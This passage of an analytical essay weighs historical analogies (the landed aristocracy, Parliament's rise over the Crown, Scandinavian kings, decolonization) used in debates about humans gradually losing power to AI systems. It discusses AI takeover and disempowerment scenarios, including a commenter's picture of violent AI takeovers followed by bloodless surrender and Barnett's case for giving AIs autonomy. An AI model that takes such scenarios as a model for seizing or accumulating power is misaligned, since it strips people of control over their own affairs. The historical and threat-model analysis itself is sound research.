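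The same problem affects the slow declines that people cite in arguments about AI. A favourite example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth and ran the government before the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within a century or two.

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the example as a warning to people who expect humans to stay in charge of an AI-run economy because humans will own the capital. Millidge argues that owning capital did not protect the aristocrats' position. The growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and much of the gain went to newcomers who understood the new businesses better than the landowners did.

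Millidge also offers a calculation. Suppose that in each round of growth existing owners capture 99% of the new value and newcomers get the rest. If each round dwarfs the wealth that came before it, the original owners' share of the economy after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real share going to existing owners is probably under 50%. At 50%, the original owners would have less than 1% after seven rounds. The calculation doesn't depend on the example of the aristocracy, so people can dispute its assumptions without arguing over whether that example is typical.

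David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a similar warning in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. The English aristocrats had the land and the political connections, and they could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. (Duvenaud says much the same about kings who became figureheads.)

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, quotes Millidge's passage about the aristocracy and finds it reassuring. The aristocracy lost its dominance, but many of its members did well. Some invested in industry, and most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Barnett argues that people could likewise lose most of their influence to AI systems and still live better than they do now.

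All three writers describe a completed transfer without seizure. They disagree mainly about how bad it was for the losers, and that disagreement is partly about facts. Duvenaud tentatively believes that the English aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms, while Barnett says that many kept or raised their standard of living. Millidge agrees with Barnett here, despite the essay's warning, and adds in a footnote that many aristocrats' descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industry. None of them gives figures.

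Readers of the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay tried to find some. One commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, since the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the families we still recognise as noble. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, or about 2%. If even 0.1% of people in Britain today were landed gentry living off their rents, there would be some 68,000 of them, but the British nobles under discussion numbered about 1,500. Most of the old class is no longer recognised as noble, and we can learn little about them from the average wealth of those who still are. One participant rightly asked for a pie chart of what had become of the typical aristocrat.

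Another comment in that discussion cited the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and China's Qing dynasty, and complained that "you notice the royals who made it not the royals who didn't". This turns the critics' own objection back on them, since people who cite England may be remembering the families that survived, just as people who cite Rome may be remembering the seizures.

Millidge acknowledges that the aristocracy's decline was violent in many countries and peaceful in many others. "The aristocracy" is therefore dozens of cases, one for each country, and a writer who chooses England has picked one of the calmer ones. A researcher could instead start with, for example, every European country in 1750 and record whether its landed class lost control and whether the loss came through revolution, land reform, foreign conquest or slow dilution. That would be far from a sample of all gradual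 power shifts, but it would be better evidence than a single country.

It would still matter that aristocrats come to mind because they lost power. A ruling group that kept its power through a great economic change makes a much duller story. Millidge does look beyond the losers at one point, observing that the countries where aristocrats still have the most control tend to be poor ones that never fully industrialised. Geddes asks for this kind of comparison, but the essay gives no data for it, and the cause could run the other way, with strong landowners holding industry back.

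Barnett went further in a comment on the announcement of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, writing that economic growth and new technology commonly cause groups to lose relative power, with the aristocracy as "a chief example". This is a claim about how often such losses happen, but Barnett names only one example.

Lukas Finnveden raised a different objection in the discussion under Barnett's essay. Finnveden wrote that other people overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, but AI systems may never earn more than they cost to run, because anyone could make more copies and drive the wage down. Humans would also start out owning everything. If that is right, the mechanism behind the aristocracy's decline may be missing from the AI case, which would make the example a poor guide whether it is used to warn or to reassure.

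### Choosing the comparison

Barnett had already complained in 2024 that people writing about AI risk choose analogies for the image they evoke. Barnett criticized a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem sweet until it grows up and tears off its owner's face. Barnett asked why the animal had to be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee shows a friendly upbringing *can* end badly. But the example gives no reason to think a bad ending is likely, just as a golden retriever would give no reason to think a good one is.

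Barnett accepted analogies that explain an idea or help people picture it. But anyone who uses an analogy to set a base rate should search for all the relevant examples, including those that evoke the wrong picture. By that standard, the aristocracy passage in Barnett's own essay is mostly acceptable, because Barnett offers it as an illustration of what a peaceful transition "might vaguely look like", but the comment about what commonly happens to groups needs the full search.

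Some readers defended the analogies. One pointed out that people can always argue about which cases belong in a reference class, so a base rate settles less than it seems to. The same reader thought that Barnett's preferred alternative, extrapolating from current trends, relied on intuitions that were harder to inspect than an explicit analogy. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who expects a count to end the argument, but people who disagree over a published list of cases can at least say which ones they would add or remove and see how much the base rate changes.

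An online bank of AI safety analogies similarly warns that anyone who uses an analogy as evidence for a base rate must cover the whole reference class, rather than pick only the favourable examples. This applies to critics of the famous list as much as to the people who cite it. Critics can show that "slow shifts usually end in seizure" is unproven by showing that seizures are more likely to be remembered. But to claim that seizures are rare, they also need to count the cases and defend each decision to record one as peaceful.

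## Whether Parliament displaced the Crown without a decisive event

The rise of the British Parliament is the critics' leading example of a slow shift that ended quietly. Medieval English kings chose their own ministers, led their own armies and could spend the customs revenue. The British monarch today fits the description in International IDEA's *Constitutional Monarchs in Parliamentary Democracies* of a hereditary, symbolic head of state with no executive or policymaking power. Nobody can date the change to a single day. But during it the English fought a civil war, executed one king and drove out another, so the example supports the critics only if there is a reason to set those events aside.

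### From Magna Carta to the Restoration

*Is The King Above The Law?* (2021), an essay on rulers and legal limits, traces the English tradition of lawful dissent and rebellion back at least to Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215. If the story starts there, the Crown declined over eight centuries, and the wars were episodes in that decline.

But Parliament didn't gain power steadily over that time. Late medieval kings across western Europe let parliaments approve special taxes in exchange for money for wars, and most of those parliaments later lost that power. *War and the Rise of Parliaments* (De Magalhaes and Giovannoni, 2022) compares England with Castile, France and Portugal between 1350 and 1700. Its model links both the calling of parliaments and the eventual switch to parliamentary rule to the risks of war and to the monarch's economic relationship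 with the commercial elite. If those were the causes, England's Parliament could have lost its power too, and in 1639 it seemed to be losing it. Charles I had governed for ten years without a Parliament, and he called one in 1640 only because he needed money to fight the Scots.

A well-informed observer in 1639 could have said that power was drifting toward the king, which makes it harder to use the civil war as an example of a seizure that followed a long drift toward Parliament.

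Fighting began in 1642, months after Charles entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five members, who had already left. Parliament's army won. In December 1648 its soldiers shut out the members who wanted to keep negotiating with the king, and the few who remained set up the court that condemned him the next month. So the people who executed Charles had also just taken power from most of Parliament. In 1653 the army's general, Oliver Cromwell, sent in troops to expel the rest.

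The monarchy returned in 1660 under Charles I's son, Charles II. Eleven years is a short time in a shift that lasted centuries, so 1649 counts as a decisive seizure only on a loose reading of "cannot soon recover". The Crown didn't regain all its powers, since the 1641 laws abolishing Star Chamber and taxation without consent stayed in force. But Charles II still chose his ministers, and he ruled without Parliament for his last four years.

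### What historians dispute about 1688

His brother James II, a Catholic, claimed the right to set aside the laws that kept Catholics out of office. Seven prominent Englishmen invited William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic and James's son-in-law, to intervene. William landed in November 1688 with roughly 15,000 soldiers. Many of James's officers deserted, and by the end of the year he had fled to France. A specially elected assembly offered William and his wife Mary the throne along with a declaration of rights, which Parliament then made law.

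Historians disagree about what kind of event the revolution of 1688 was. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay described an orderly, defensive revolution, in which the nation restored its old laws against James II, who had broken them. Steven Pincus argued in a 2009 book that it was violent, popular and divisive, and that James and his opponents fought over rival plans for a modern state. Jonathan Israel and others have stressed the Dutch invasion, which William of Orange undertook largely to bring England into his war against France. The old label "bloodless" fits England much better than Ireland and Scotland, where James's supporters fought on and thousands died.

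On all of these accounts, an armed force removed James II within two months, and neither he nor his heirs ever got the throne back. If the throne is what counts, 1688 was a decisive seizure. It is less clear from the accounts that Parliament did the seizing. Parliament hadn't met since 1685, and William commanded the army. As king, he chose his own ministers, ran foreign policy and vetoed several bills. Parliament gained regular meetings and a firm hold on taxation, but it was still far from controlling the government. The shift from Crown to Parliament took at least another 150 years to complete.

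### The quiet part

Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in March 1708. (*The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, by Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast, gives 1707, the year by the calendar England then used.) Later monarchs stopped using the veto, and its use eventually became unthinkable, though no law abolished it.

Control over ministers shifted more slowly, and sometimes back toward the Crown. Robert Walpole, who led the government for two decades, resigned in 1742 when he could no longer command a majority in the Commons. Lord North's ministry resigned in 1782 for much the same reason. But in December 1783 George III dismissed a ministry that did have a majority and appointed the younger William Pitt, who won the election that followed. In 1834 William IV likewise dismissed Lord Melbourne's ministry and appointed Robert Peel, whose party gained seats in the next election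 but fell short of a majority. Peel resigned within months, Melbourne returned, and no monarch has dismissed a ministry since.

Those two dismissals are the best evidence the critics have. The Crown succeeded the first time but failed when it tried again fifty years later, so something had changed in between without a coup.

Parliament may not have fully displaced the Crown even by 1834. Stepan, Linz and Minoves (2014), in *Democratic Parliamentary Monarchies*, distinguish a constitutional monarchy, in which a government needs the support of both monarch and parliament, from a democratic parliamentary monarchy, in which only a freely elected parliament makes and unmakes governments. They think Britain became the second only after the First World War. When William Gladstone, the prime minister, backed self-government for Ireland in 1885, Queen Victoria schemed with members of his party to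 form a coalition against him. In 1914 her grandson George V considered vetoing Irish self-government, and Stepan, Linz and Minoves credit the outbreak of war with averting a constitutional crisis.

Ginsburg and colleagues report that the political scientist Adam Przeworski has listed still other dates, including 1688, the first mention of parliamentary responsibility in a speech in 1711, the first resignation of a whole cabinet in 1782 and the first partisan government in 1803. Scholars don't disagree like this about the date of Chile's 1973 coup. The spread of dates is some evidence that no single act transferred power from the Crown to Parliament.

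Another approach is to stop looking for a single date. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Davidsson searched histories of eleven West European countries for how each government fell. A statistical model then estimates, at each point in time, the probability that the government in office will end without the monarch or president being involved. The result is a curve between 0 and 1. It drops when a head of state forces a government out or saves one that parliament wants to remove, which Davidsson counts against parliamentary rule, and rises when governments fall without such intervention.

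By this measure, parliaments gained control in the twentieth century almost everywhere except Britain, the Netherlands and the French Third Republic. Britain's date is earlier than the one Stepan and colleagues give, probably because neither Victoria's scheming nor George V's thoughts of a veto brought down a government.

### How the dates decide the verdict

Davidsson's British series begins in 1721, when Parliament could conceivably have forced a cabinet to resign. That is a sensible start for a study of how governments fall, but it leaves out the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. The smooth British curve is therefore poor evidence that such shifts are peaceful, because the series starts after the violence.

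The same country can supply almost any ending, depending on the years a historian includes.

| Period | Main events | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1215 to 1660 | The army wins a civil war and the king loses his head, but the monarchy returns | Reversal |
| 1215 to 1689 | An invading army removes James II for good | Decisive seizure if the throne is what counts, stable sharing if control of the government is |
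| 1689 to 1800 | The veto lapses, but George III can still install a ministry | Stable sharing |
| 1689 to today | The Crown loses the veto and then its ministers | Completed transfer without seizure |
| 1215 to today | Two kings fall by force, and most of the Crown's remaining power goes later, without force | Completed transfer, with seizures on the way |

Critics who cite Britain as a peaceful case are usually using the fourth row, the shift after 1689. They can argue that 1689 set up new rules and that the shift under those rules is a separate case. But the rules came from the seizure, and the quiet shift might not have happened without it. Ending the account in 1689 is the opposite mistake, similar to the one Hirschman made with Chilean inflation.

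A fairer method would choose the start and end dates by a test unrelated to violence. A historian could start, for example, when Parliament first won the right to refuse taxes and end when a monarch last removed a government. The case would then run from the Middle Ages to 1834 and include the civil war and the Revolution of 1688.

The British case therefore doesn't fully support either side, because the shift included at least one decisive seizure, the overthrow of James II, but didn't end in one. It is a counterexample to the claim that gradual shifts end in seizures. But people who want to know whether they need to guard against a seizure care about the whole period, not just how it ended. A count of power shifts should therefore record separately whether each shift included a seizure and whether it ended in one.

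### The argument over kings

In 2025 some readers of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued over this history on the website LessWrong. The post had doubted that the people at the head of states and AI companies would lose power as long as AI systems did what their developers wanted. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in reply why formal power should go on producing real power. Much of what the British state does, it does in the king's name. The tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from a line of bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what people paid and could use the money, and the present king has next to none in either. (David Duvenaud made a similar point in the interview with Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything ended up with so little room to manoeuvre.)

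Another commenter objected that this "wasn't a seamless, subtle process". Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. The commenter argued that only then did Parliament ask British kings for the rest of their powers, and that the kings gave way to keep their castles and their lives. The commenter concluded that the matching AI scenario would be violent AI takeovers in some countries followed by bloodless surrender in others, which is much closer to the older fear of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

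Some of the history here is wrong. William III didn't give up most of the royal powers in 1689, and Parliament imposed the taxes that provoked the Americans. More seriously, fear of ending up like Louis XVI can't explain the lapse of the veto, Walpole's fall or North's resignation, because all three came well before Louis died in 1793.

Memories of 1649 and 1688 could explain why later kings gave way, however, so the commenter's main idea survives. Fear also seems to have worked at later moments. In 1832, after riots and a political crisis, William IV agreed to create enough new lords to get a bill widening the vote through the House of Lords. Three years later, without pressure from a mob, he took Melbourne back as prime minister because Peel couldn't win votes in the Commons. We can't observe how George III or William IV would have behaved if no English king had ever been executed.

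The same commenter also offered a gentler explanation. Most of the best writers were commoners, aristocrats read them, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe the people should have more power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because nobody on its own side was as witty. The commenter thought this might not happen again with AI. If AI makes engaging writing easy to produce, a pro-human side with 1% of the resources might still produce work as appealing as its rivals'. Such persuasion is a real alternative to fear as an explanation, but the commenter names no king who gave up a power because of a book.

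Another reply questioned whether medieval kings were absolute to begin with. They claimed complete power, but they depended on great landowners who could remove them, and in return they settled the landowners' disputes. On this view, kings became vulnerable when they gained the power they had always claimed, because the nobles then had less reason to want a king. If so, "absolute king to powerless figurehead" misdescribes the shift, since the early kings had less power to lose than the phrase suggests.

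### When a declining king fights

Ginsburg and colleagues have a simple model that helps sort out the disagreement. A monarch and a group of powerful civilians divide something worth 1 in total, such as control over the government. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Let *S* be the monarch's share, *p* the monarch's chance of winning a fight, and *c* the damage a fight would do to each side.

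The monarch can expect *p* − *c* from fighting, so any share at least that large is acceptable. The civilians can expect (1 − *p*) − *c*, so they will let the monarch have anything up to *p* + *c*. Peace is possible whenever

*p* − *c* ≤ *S* ≤ *p* + *c*.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and both sides think the king has a 60% chance of winning. Any royal share between 0.5 and 0.7 keeps the peace. If his chance later falls to 30%, and both sides know it, the peaceful range falls to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the king accepts a smaller share without a fight. But if the king still thinks his chance is 60% while the civilians think it is 30%, he will demand at least 0.5 and they will offer at most 0.4, so they fight. In general, a fight breaks out when the king's estimate of his chance exceeds the civilians' estimate by more than 2*c*.

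In this model, a long decline needn't end in a fight if both sides can see it happening, which favours the critics. But the model also supports the commenter, because the king's share depends at every step on how he would do in a war. A peaceful concession is therefore a response to a threat, even if nobody ever voices it.

The model might also explain why the British sequence began violently and ended quietly. A war shows both sides who is stronger. After 1649 and 1688 it was harder for a king to overrate his chances, and later disagreements could stay small enough to settle. This inference from the model would be hard to check because there is no record of George III's estimate of *p*.

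The model assumes that neither side gains by striking first, and this assumption matters a great deal for seizures of power. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*. The monarch now needs a share of at least *p* + *f* − *c*, and the civilians will allow at most *p* − *f* + *c*. If *f* is larger than *c*, no division satisfies both, and they fight even if the monarch's decline is slow and visible and they agree about who is stronger.

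### Scandinavia

Some Scandinavian kings gave way without a war, and historians know something about their reasons.

The usual date for parliamentary control in Norway is 1884, when parliament impeached the prime minister and his colleagues, a court removed them, and King Oscar II appointed the leader of the opposition. But Davidsson dates secure parliamentary control to the 1900s. Monarchs in Norway, Denmark, Belgium and Italy continued to force governments or prime ministers to resign even when a parliamentary majority elected by all adult men was willing to keep them.

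The usual date for the start of parliamentary government in Denmark is 1901, when Christian IX first accepted a government that had the confidence of the elected lower house. In 1920 his grandson Christian X told the prime minister to claim Central Schleswig, a border area that had just voted to stay German. The prime minister refused. Stepan and colleagues say the king sacked him, while Grand (2023), in *How Monarchies End*, says he resigned in protest. The king then appointed a government of his own. Crowds came out in Copenhagen, and the king, with the Bolshevik takeover of Russia fresh in his mind, backed down. No Danish monarch has tried to impose a government since.

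In Sweden, Gustaf V publicly sided with a march of farmers against his own Liberal government in 1914, and the government resigned. In 1917 he accepted a government based on the majority in the lower house. Stepan and colleagues prefer to date the change to 1918, when he agreed to let all men vote for both houses. The German and Russian thrones had fallen by then, and some Swedes were calling for a republic or even a revolution.

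The Danish and Swedish cases are better evidence for the commenter's idea than the British one. Both kings gave in without bloodshed at home, partly because of the violent revolutions abroad in 1917 and 1918. Counting Denmark, Sweden and Russia as three unrelated cases would overlook this connection. Norway fits less well, since no comparable revolutions were under way in 1884.

### France, Russia and Germany

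The monarchies that fell violently fit the argument from past seizures poorly, because few of them had been losing power gradually for long. France's national assembly, the Estates-General, hadn't met for 175 years when Louis XVI called it in 1789, and revolutionaries deposed him three years later. Nicholas II of Russia conceded an elected parliament after the revolution of 1905, took back much of what he had conceded, and fell in 1917.

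Germany comes closest. From 1871 its parliament was elected by all adult men and had considerable power over the budget, but the emperor still appointed the chancellor and commanded the army. Politicians made the chancellor answerable to parliament in October 1918, when the war was already lost. Twelve days after the reform took effect, a revolution ended the monarchy. A study that ended within those twelve days would have recorded a completed transfer of power without a seizure.

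Defeat in war separates the violent endings from the quiet ones at least as well as the pace of the shift does. Stepan and colleagues observe that the First World War destroyed every major monarchy that entered it with a strong ruler and finished on the losing side. Denmark and Sweden had stayed neutral, and Britain won. But most of the lost wars in Geddes's Latin American cases led to no revolution, which is a reason for caution.

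Stepan and colleagues also propose that a monarch is more likely to accept a powerless role when political pressure is strong, when few relatives hold high office, when the state needs taxes, when the change won't hand power to a long-excluded ethnic or religious group, and when foreign allies don't object. A king with oil money and hundreds of princes in senior posts has much less reason to bargain. Their explanation is plausible and accounts well for the contrast they draw between Europe and the Gulf, but they illustrate it with selected countries and don't test it on all monarchies.

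Grand suggests that each time a ruler uses force, it damages the people and institutions that could have negotiated a peaceful way out, which makes further violence more likely. Monarchies should therefore tend either to become ceremonial peacefully or to end in a violent coup. England is an obvious problem for this idea, because it had a civil war, an execution and an invasion, and its monarchy still became ceremonial by peaceful means.

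### When the losing side seizes power

Sweden had an earlier period of parliamentary rule, which ended very differently. From about 1720 its parliament controlled the council that governed the country. By the 1750s the king had so little say that the council could use a stamp of his signature when he refused to sign. A writer in 1770 could have cited Sweden as proof that a parliament can displace a king quietly.

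On 19 August 1772 the new king, Gustav III, won over the guards officers in Stockholm and locked up the council. Two days later, with troops around the building, parliament accepted a constitution that gave him back most of the power his predecessors had lost. Nobody died in the coup. Parliament regained a real share of power only in 1809, after officers had overthrown Gustav's son, and took more than another century to win full control.

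This gradual shift ended in a decisive seizure, as the argument from past seizures predicts, but the side that had been losing power carried it out. Gustav still had the title, the ceremonies and the loyalty of some soldiers, which were enough because he acted by surprise. An office that has lost its power can still be dangerous, because it can give someone a claim to obedience when they try to seize power.

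Other declining kings tried to recover power with a sudden move. Charles I entered the Commons in 1642 to arrest five members, and Christian X replaced his government in 1920. Both attempts failed, and Charles's helped start the civil war that led to his execution. A researcher who looks only for seizures by the rising side will miss Sweden's 1772 coup or, worse, classify it as a simple reversal. The AI equivalent would be a forcible attempt by some or all people to take back control from AI systems that had been gaining it.

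### Why powerless monarchies last

Most monarchies that lose their power peacefully don't go on to stage coups, and many are very stable. Ginsburg and colleagues explain this by treating a powerless monarch as a kind of insurance. When rival parties reach a crisis and each suspects the other of trying to end elections, someone who stands outside the contest may be able to broker a deal. If the monarch succeeds with probability *q*, the deal is worth *S*′ to one of the parties, and a fight would be worth *p* − *c*, then in a crisis the monarch is worth having to that party whenever

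*q*(*S*′ − *p* + *c*) > *R*,

where *R* is what the party pays toward keeping the monarchy. Crises are rare, so over the long run the left side has to be large or *R* small.

Spain is the best example of a crown protecting democracy. When soldiers attempted a coup in February 1981, King Juan Carlos publicly opposed it, which strengthened the monarchy. King Constantine of Greece had sided with the colonels who took power in 1967, and Greek voters abolished the monarchy in 1974. Ginsburg and colleagues write that the king of Thailand recognised coups for decades, so a crown can also help those who overthrow a government.

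This also partly answers Duvenaud's question about why kings keep only a small surplus. A crown without power can keep collecting *R* because it is cheap and occasionally useful. Duvenaud grants that humans might likewise collect a small rent forever from an economy run by AI, but thinks they would be very vulnerable. At least in the model, the payment makes sense only while the monarch has something to offer in return.

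Looking only at surviving monarchies can make it seem that kings usually give up power peacefully. Morris and Hazell, in *European Monarchies*, point out that in a 2018 ranking four of the world's top five democracies were monarchies, as were nine of the top fifteen, but the ranking leaves out monarchies that no longer exist. According to figures that Grand takes from the *Economist*, there were nearly 160 monarchies in 1900 and forty in 2019. Some of those that vanished fell to coups or revolutions, others to foreign annexation or a referendum, and without sorting them we can't tell how often a declining monarchy ended by force. Even Britain, which counts as a survivor, had two kings who lost their thrones.

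## Whether decolonization was negotiated or forced

The critics also often cite the end of Europe's overseas empires. Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* counts 97 such colonies in 1925. In 1958 the historian Hans Kohn, quoted in *Decolonization and Revolution*, suggested that future historians might consider the end of European rule a greater revolution than Lenin's in 1917, though a "less conspicuous" one. This fits the critics' argument, since the Russian Revolution is much better known than, for example, the end of British rule in Botswana.

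But the example helps them only if most colonies gained independence peacefully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Did Decolonization Reshape the World?* contrasts Ghana and India, where popular movements used nonviolent protest, with Kenya and Vietnam, where rebels fought long wars. We need to count the cases to learn which kind was more common.

### What the counts show

*Measuring the Impacts of Colonialism* (Ziltener, Künzler and Walter, 2017) scored 83 countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. One measure records how the colonial power handed over the civil service, the courts and the security forces.

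| Transfer of the administration | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned and very gradual, or not applicable | 52 | 63% |
| Short preparation, no conflict | 16 | 19% |
| Very quick and disorderly | 15 | 18% |

About four in five colonies appear to have had an orderly transfer of power. Seven "not applicable" countries in the sample, including Japan, Turkey and Mongolia, were never full colonies, but even if all seven are in the top row, excluding them lowers the orderly share only from 82% to 80%.

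The larger problem is that an orderly handover of offices isn't the same as a peaceful exit. When Guinea voted for immediate independence in 1958, France pulled out its officials, took the files and sabotaged what it couldn't carry, but there was no war. Malaysia's handover was more orderly, with 44.5% of civil servants still British just after independence in 1957, yet British troops had been fighting communist insurgents there since 1948.

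The same researchers separately score violence during decolonization. The University of Zurich's *Level of Colonial Violence (VIOL)* classes an armed war of independence as massive violence, and armed suppression of riots, strikes, demonstrations or isolated attacks as moderate. Anything less violent scores zero.

*Online Appendix for "Critical Junctures"* (Wantchékon and García-Ponce, 2014) summarises each African country's independence movement in enough detail to try this rule. The countries are listed alphabetically, and a country's initial has nothing to do with how colonial rule ended there. Three of the first eleven, Algeria, Angola and Cameroon, had wars of independence (27%). Cape Verde might be a fourth (36%), since its independence party fought a war, but mostly in Guinea-Bissau. If the eleven were a random draw, a count of three would be consistent with a true share anywhere from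 about 6% to 61%.

Only Botswana and Equatorial Guinea count as nonviolent on any reading. Wantchékon and García-Ponce call Egypt's path "relatively peaceful", although about 800 Egyptians had died by July 1919 in the unrest that followed the arrest of nationalist leaders. Whether Benin, Chad and Burkina Faso count as nonviolent depends on when decolonization began. A war in Burkina Faso in 1915 and 1916 killed at least 30,000 Africans, but it was caused by military conscription, and independence came more than forty years later. Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017) places the decisive phase in the three decades after the Second World War, but the longer history it describes, which goes back to the years after the First, includes more of the killing.

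The choice of region and period matters at least as much. Most of mainland Spanish America left the Spanish empire through war in the early nineteenth century, and those countries aren't among the 83. *Civilized Barbarism* analyses 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, but even a list that long can't settle the question, because it leaves out every colony that became independent without a war.

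The evidence broadly suggests that most colonies in Africa and Asia avoided a war of independence, though a substantial minority did not. In many of the colonies that avoided war, the authorities still shot at crowds. Colonial rule therefore did not always end in war, but the evidence doesn't justify calling the process peaceful.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

The settler dominions of Canada, Australia and New Zealand come closest to a transfer of power with no decisive moment. Britain gave settlers control of domestic affairs in Canada in the late 1840s, and in New Zealand and most of Australia during the 1850s. But it kept control of foreign policy, and when it declared war in 1914, all three dominions were at war too.

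The 1931 Statute of Westminster barred the British Parliament from making laws for a dominion without that dominion's request and consent, and it let dominions pass laws that contradicted British ones. The dominions were in no hurry to use their new freedom. Australia adopted the statute only in 1942 and New Zealand in 1947. Canada left the power to amend its constitution with the British Parliament until 1982, largely because its federal and provincial governments couldn't agree on who should have it. Britain's last power to legislate for the Australian states ended in 1986.

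Britain transferred power to Canada over about 140 years, and the transfer was completed without a seizure, but it began with armed rebellions in Upper and Lower Canada in 1837 and 1838. After British troops defeated the rebels, Lord Durham's report on the causes recommended the self-government that followed. Britain had also already lost one set of American colonies by refusing to compromise.

In New Zealand, power passed from London to British settlers and their descendants. Māori lost much of their land and self-rule during the same decades, partly through wars with British and colonial troops between 1845 and 1872. A historian studying how Māori lost control of the country would record conquest and confiscation in the same period that critics cite as peaceful.

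### The Gold Coast

The Gold Coast, now Ghana, is a better test because power passed to the colonised population. In February 1948 police in Accra fired on a march of former soldiers, killing three. Riots followed in several towns, and more than twenty people died. A British commission of inquiry then recommended giving Africans a much larger part in government.

Kwame Nkrumah, who wanted independence at once, launched a campaign of strikes in 1950, and the British jailed him. His party won the election of 1951 while he was still in prison. The governor released him to lead the new government, and he became prime minister the next year.

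*What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine, 2017) treats 1954 to 1957 as a planned period of self-rule, when local leaders ran internal affairs and Britain kept control of defence and foreign policy. Many colonies had a stage like this. Across the colonies of western Europe that became independent between 1945 and 1989, the average score on a 0-to-1 democracy index nearly doubled in the last five years of colonial rule, from 0.151 to 0.295.

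Ghana became independent on 6 March 1957 under an act of the British Parliament. Britain, the side losing power, passed the act lawfully, and most of the power it confirmed had already moved. A researcher looking for a short event that settled who was in control might still mistake independence for a decisive seizure.

An independence date can also come before the real transfer of power. Britain declared Egypt independent in 1922 but kept its troops there, and in 1942 they surrounded the royal palace with tanks to make the king appoint the prime minister Britain wanted. Coding Egypt by who actually had control would put the end of the shift well after 1922.

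The 1948 shootings make the Gold Coast a case of moderate violence under the Zurich rule, but they don't make its independence a seizure. They suggest that the British began negotiating partly because they had seen what could happen if they refused, much as kings gave up powers with earlier revolutions in mind.

### Algeria

France governed northern Algeria as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there. A 1947 reform gave Algeria an elected assembly, but half its seats went to the small European electorate, and officials rigged the vote for the other half.

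The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war on 1 November 1954. Wantchékon and García-Ponce describe a mostly rural uprising in the mountains that reached the capital in 1956 and 1957, and they cite an estimate of about 200,000 deaths. France and the FLN signed the Evian Accords in March 1962, and Algeria became independent that July.

Algeria's independence was both forced and negotiated, so a dataset that allows only one label will omit part of what happened. It also wasn't a decisive seizure as defined here, because a war of more than seven years isn't a short act. Algerians hadn't been gaining control for generations beforehand, either. The case shows that a ruler who blocks a gradual shift may face a war, which is a different warning from the one people draw from Rome.

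As in Sweden in 1772, the losing side tried to seize power. In May 1958, settlers and army officers who feared that Paris would negotiate took over the government buildings in Algiers. Paratroopers from Algeria landed in Corsica. With the army threatening Paris next, the French parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle, ending the Fourth Republic. When de Gaulle moved toward Algerian independence, four retired generals seized Algiers in April 1961, but most conscripts refused to follow them and the revolt collapsed within days.

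Gradual concessions may prevent war, but the three paths don't establish this, because causation also runs the other way. Ziltener and colleagues point out that a planned transfer of power isn't possible during a war. Algeria also had a settler population that the Gold Coast lacked. *Civilized Barbarism* argues that settlers can make colonial violence worse by hardening racial attitudes and starting contests over land and labour.

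### How many separate cases there are

A peaceful exit from one colony may have depended on a war in another. France let Morocco and Tunisia go in 1956, when it had recently lost a war in Indochina and needed its troops for Algeria. Lee and Paine count a colonial war in the territory where it was fought. That rule is reasonable, but it can make a colony like Cape Verde look peaceful, because almost all the fighting for its independence happened on the mainland. One colony's exit can also influence another's without violence. Wantchékon and García-Ponce think France agreed to Cameroon's independence partly because Britain had announced a date for Nigeria's.

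Event-history studies, which estimate how likely a remaining colony was to leave in a given year, suggest how strong such outside influences were. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that this rate varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with a colony's age. If imperial power usually weakened as colonies matured, older colonies should have left at a higher rate. Strang concludes that the main causes lay outside the colonies.

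Anyone who cites decolonization as dozens of examples of a peaceful power shift is treating related cases as independent ones. In 1960 alone, more than a dozen French territories in Africa became independent, largely because of a change of policy in Paris. The evidence may amount to a handful of declining empires, each of which made many related decisions.

Strang (1994), in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, suggests an explanation for those decisions. As Britain and France gave their own citizens more political and social rights, it became harder to justify denying those rights to colonial subjects. Neither country would make those subjects full members, and both found it distasteful to crush movements that had borrowed their own ideas of nationhood. Democracies have nonetheless repeatedly fought colonial wars, as Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen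 (2003) note in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*. Brocades Zaalberg and Luttikhuis (2022), in *Beyond the League Table of Barbarity*, introduce a comparison of extreme violence in the wars the Dutch, British and French fought between 1945 and 1962.

The usual lists also leave out places that tried to become independent and failed. Hensel's *ICOW Colonial History Data Set* traces who ruled each country over the past two centuries, but covers only members of the international state system between 1816 and 2018. Western Sahara is missing because Morocco and Mauritania moved in as Spain withdrew in 1975 and 1976. East Timor declared independence from Portugal in November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. East Timor became a state only in 2002, so a list compiled in 1998 would have left out one of the bloodiest cases.

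Such omissions make decolonization look more successful, and probably more peaceful, than it was. But some of the missing cases were peaceful, such as Martinique and Réunion, which became French departments in 1946 and are still part of France. A fair count would include every territory under colonial rule in a given year, whatever happened to it later.

### What the losing side kept

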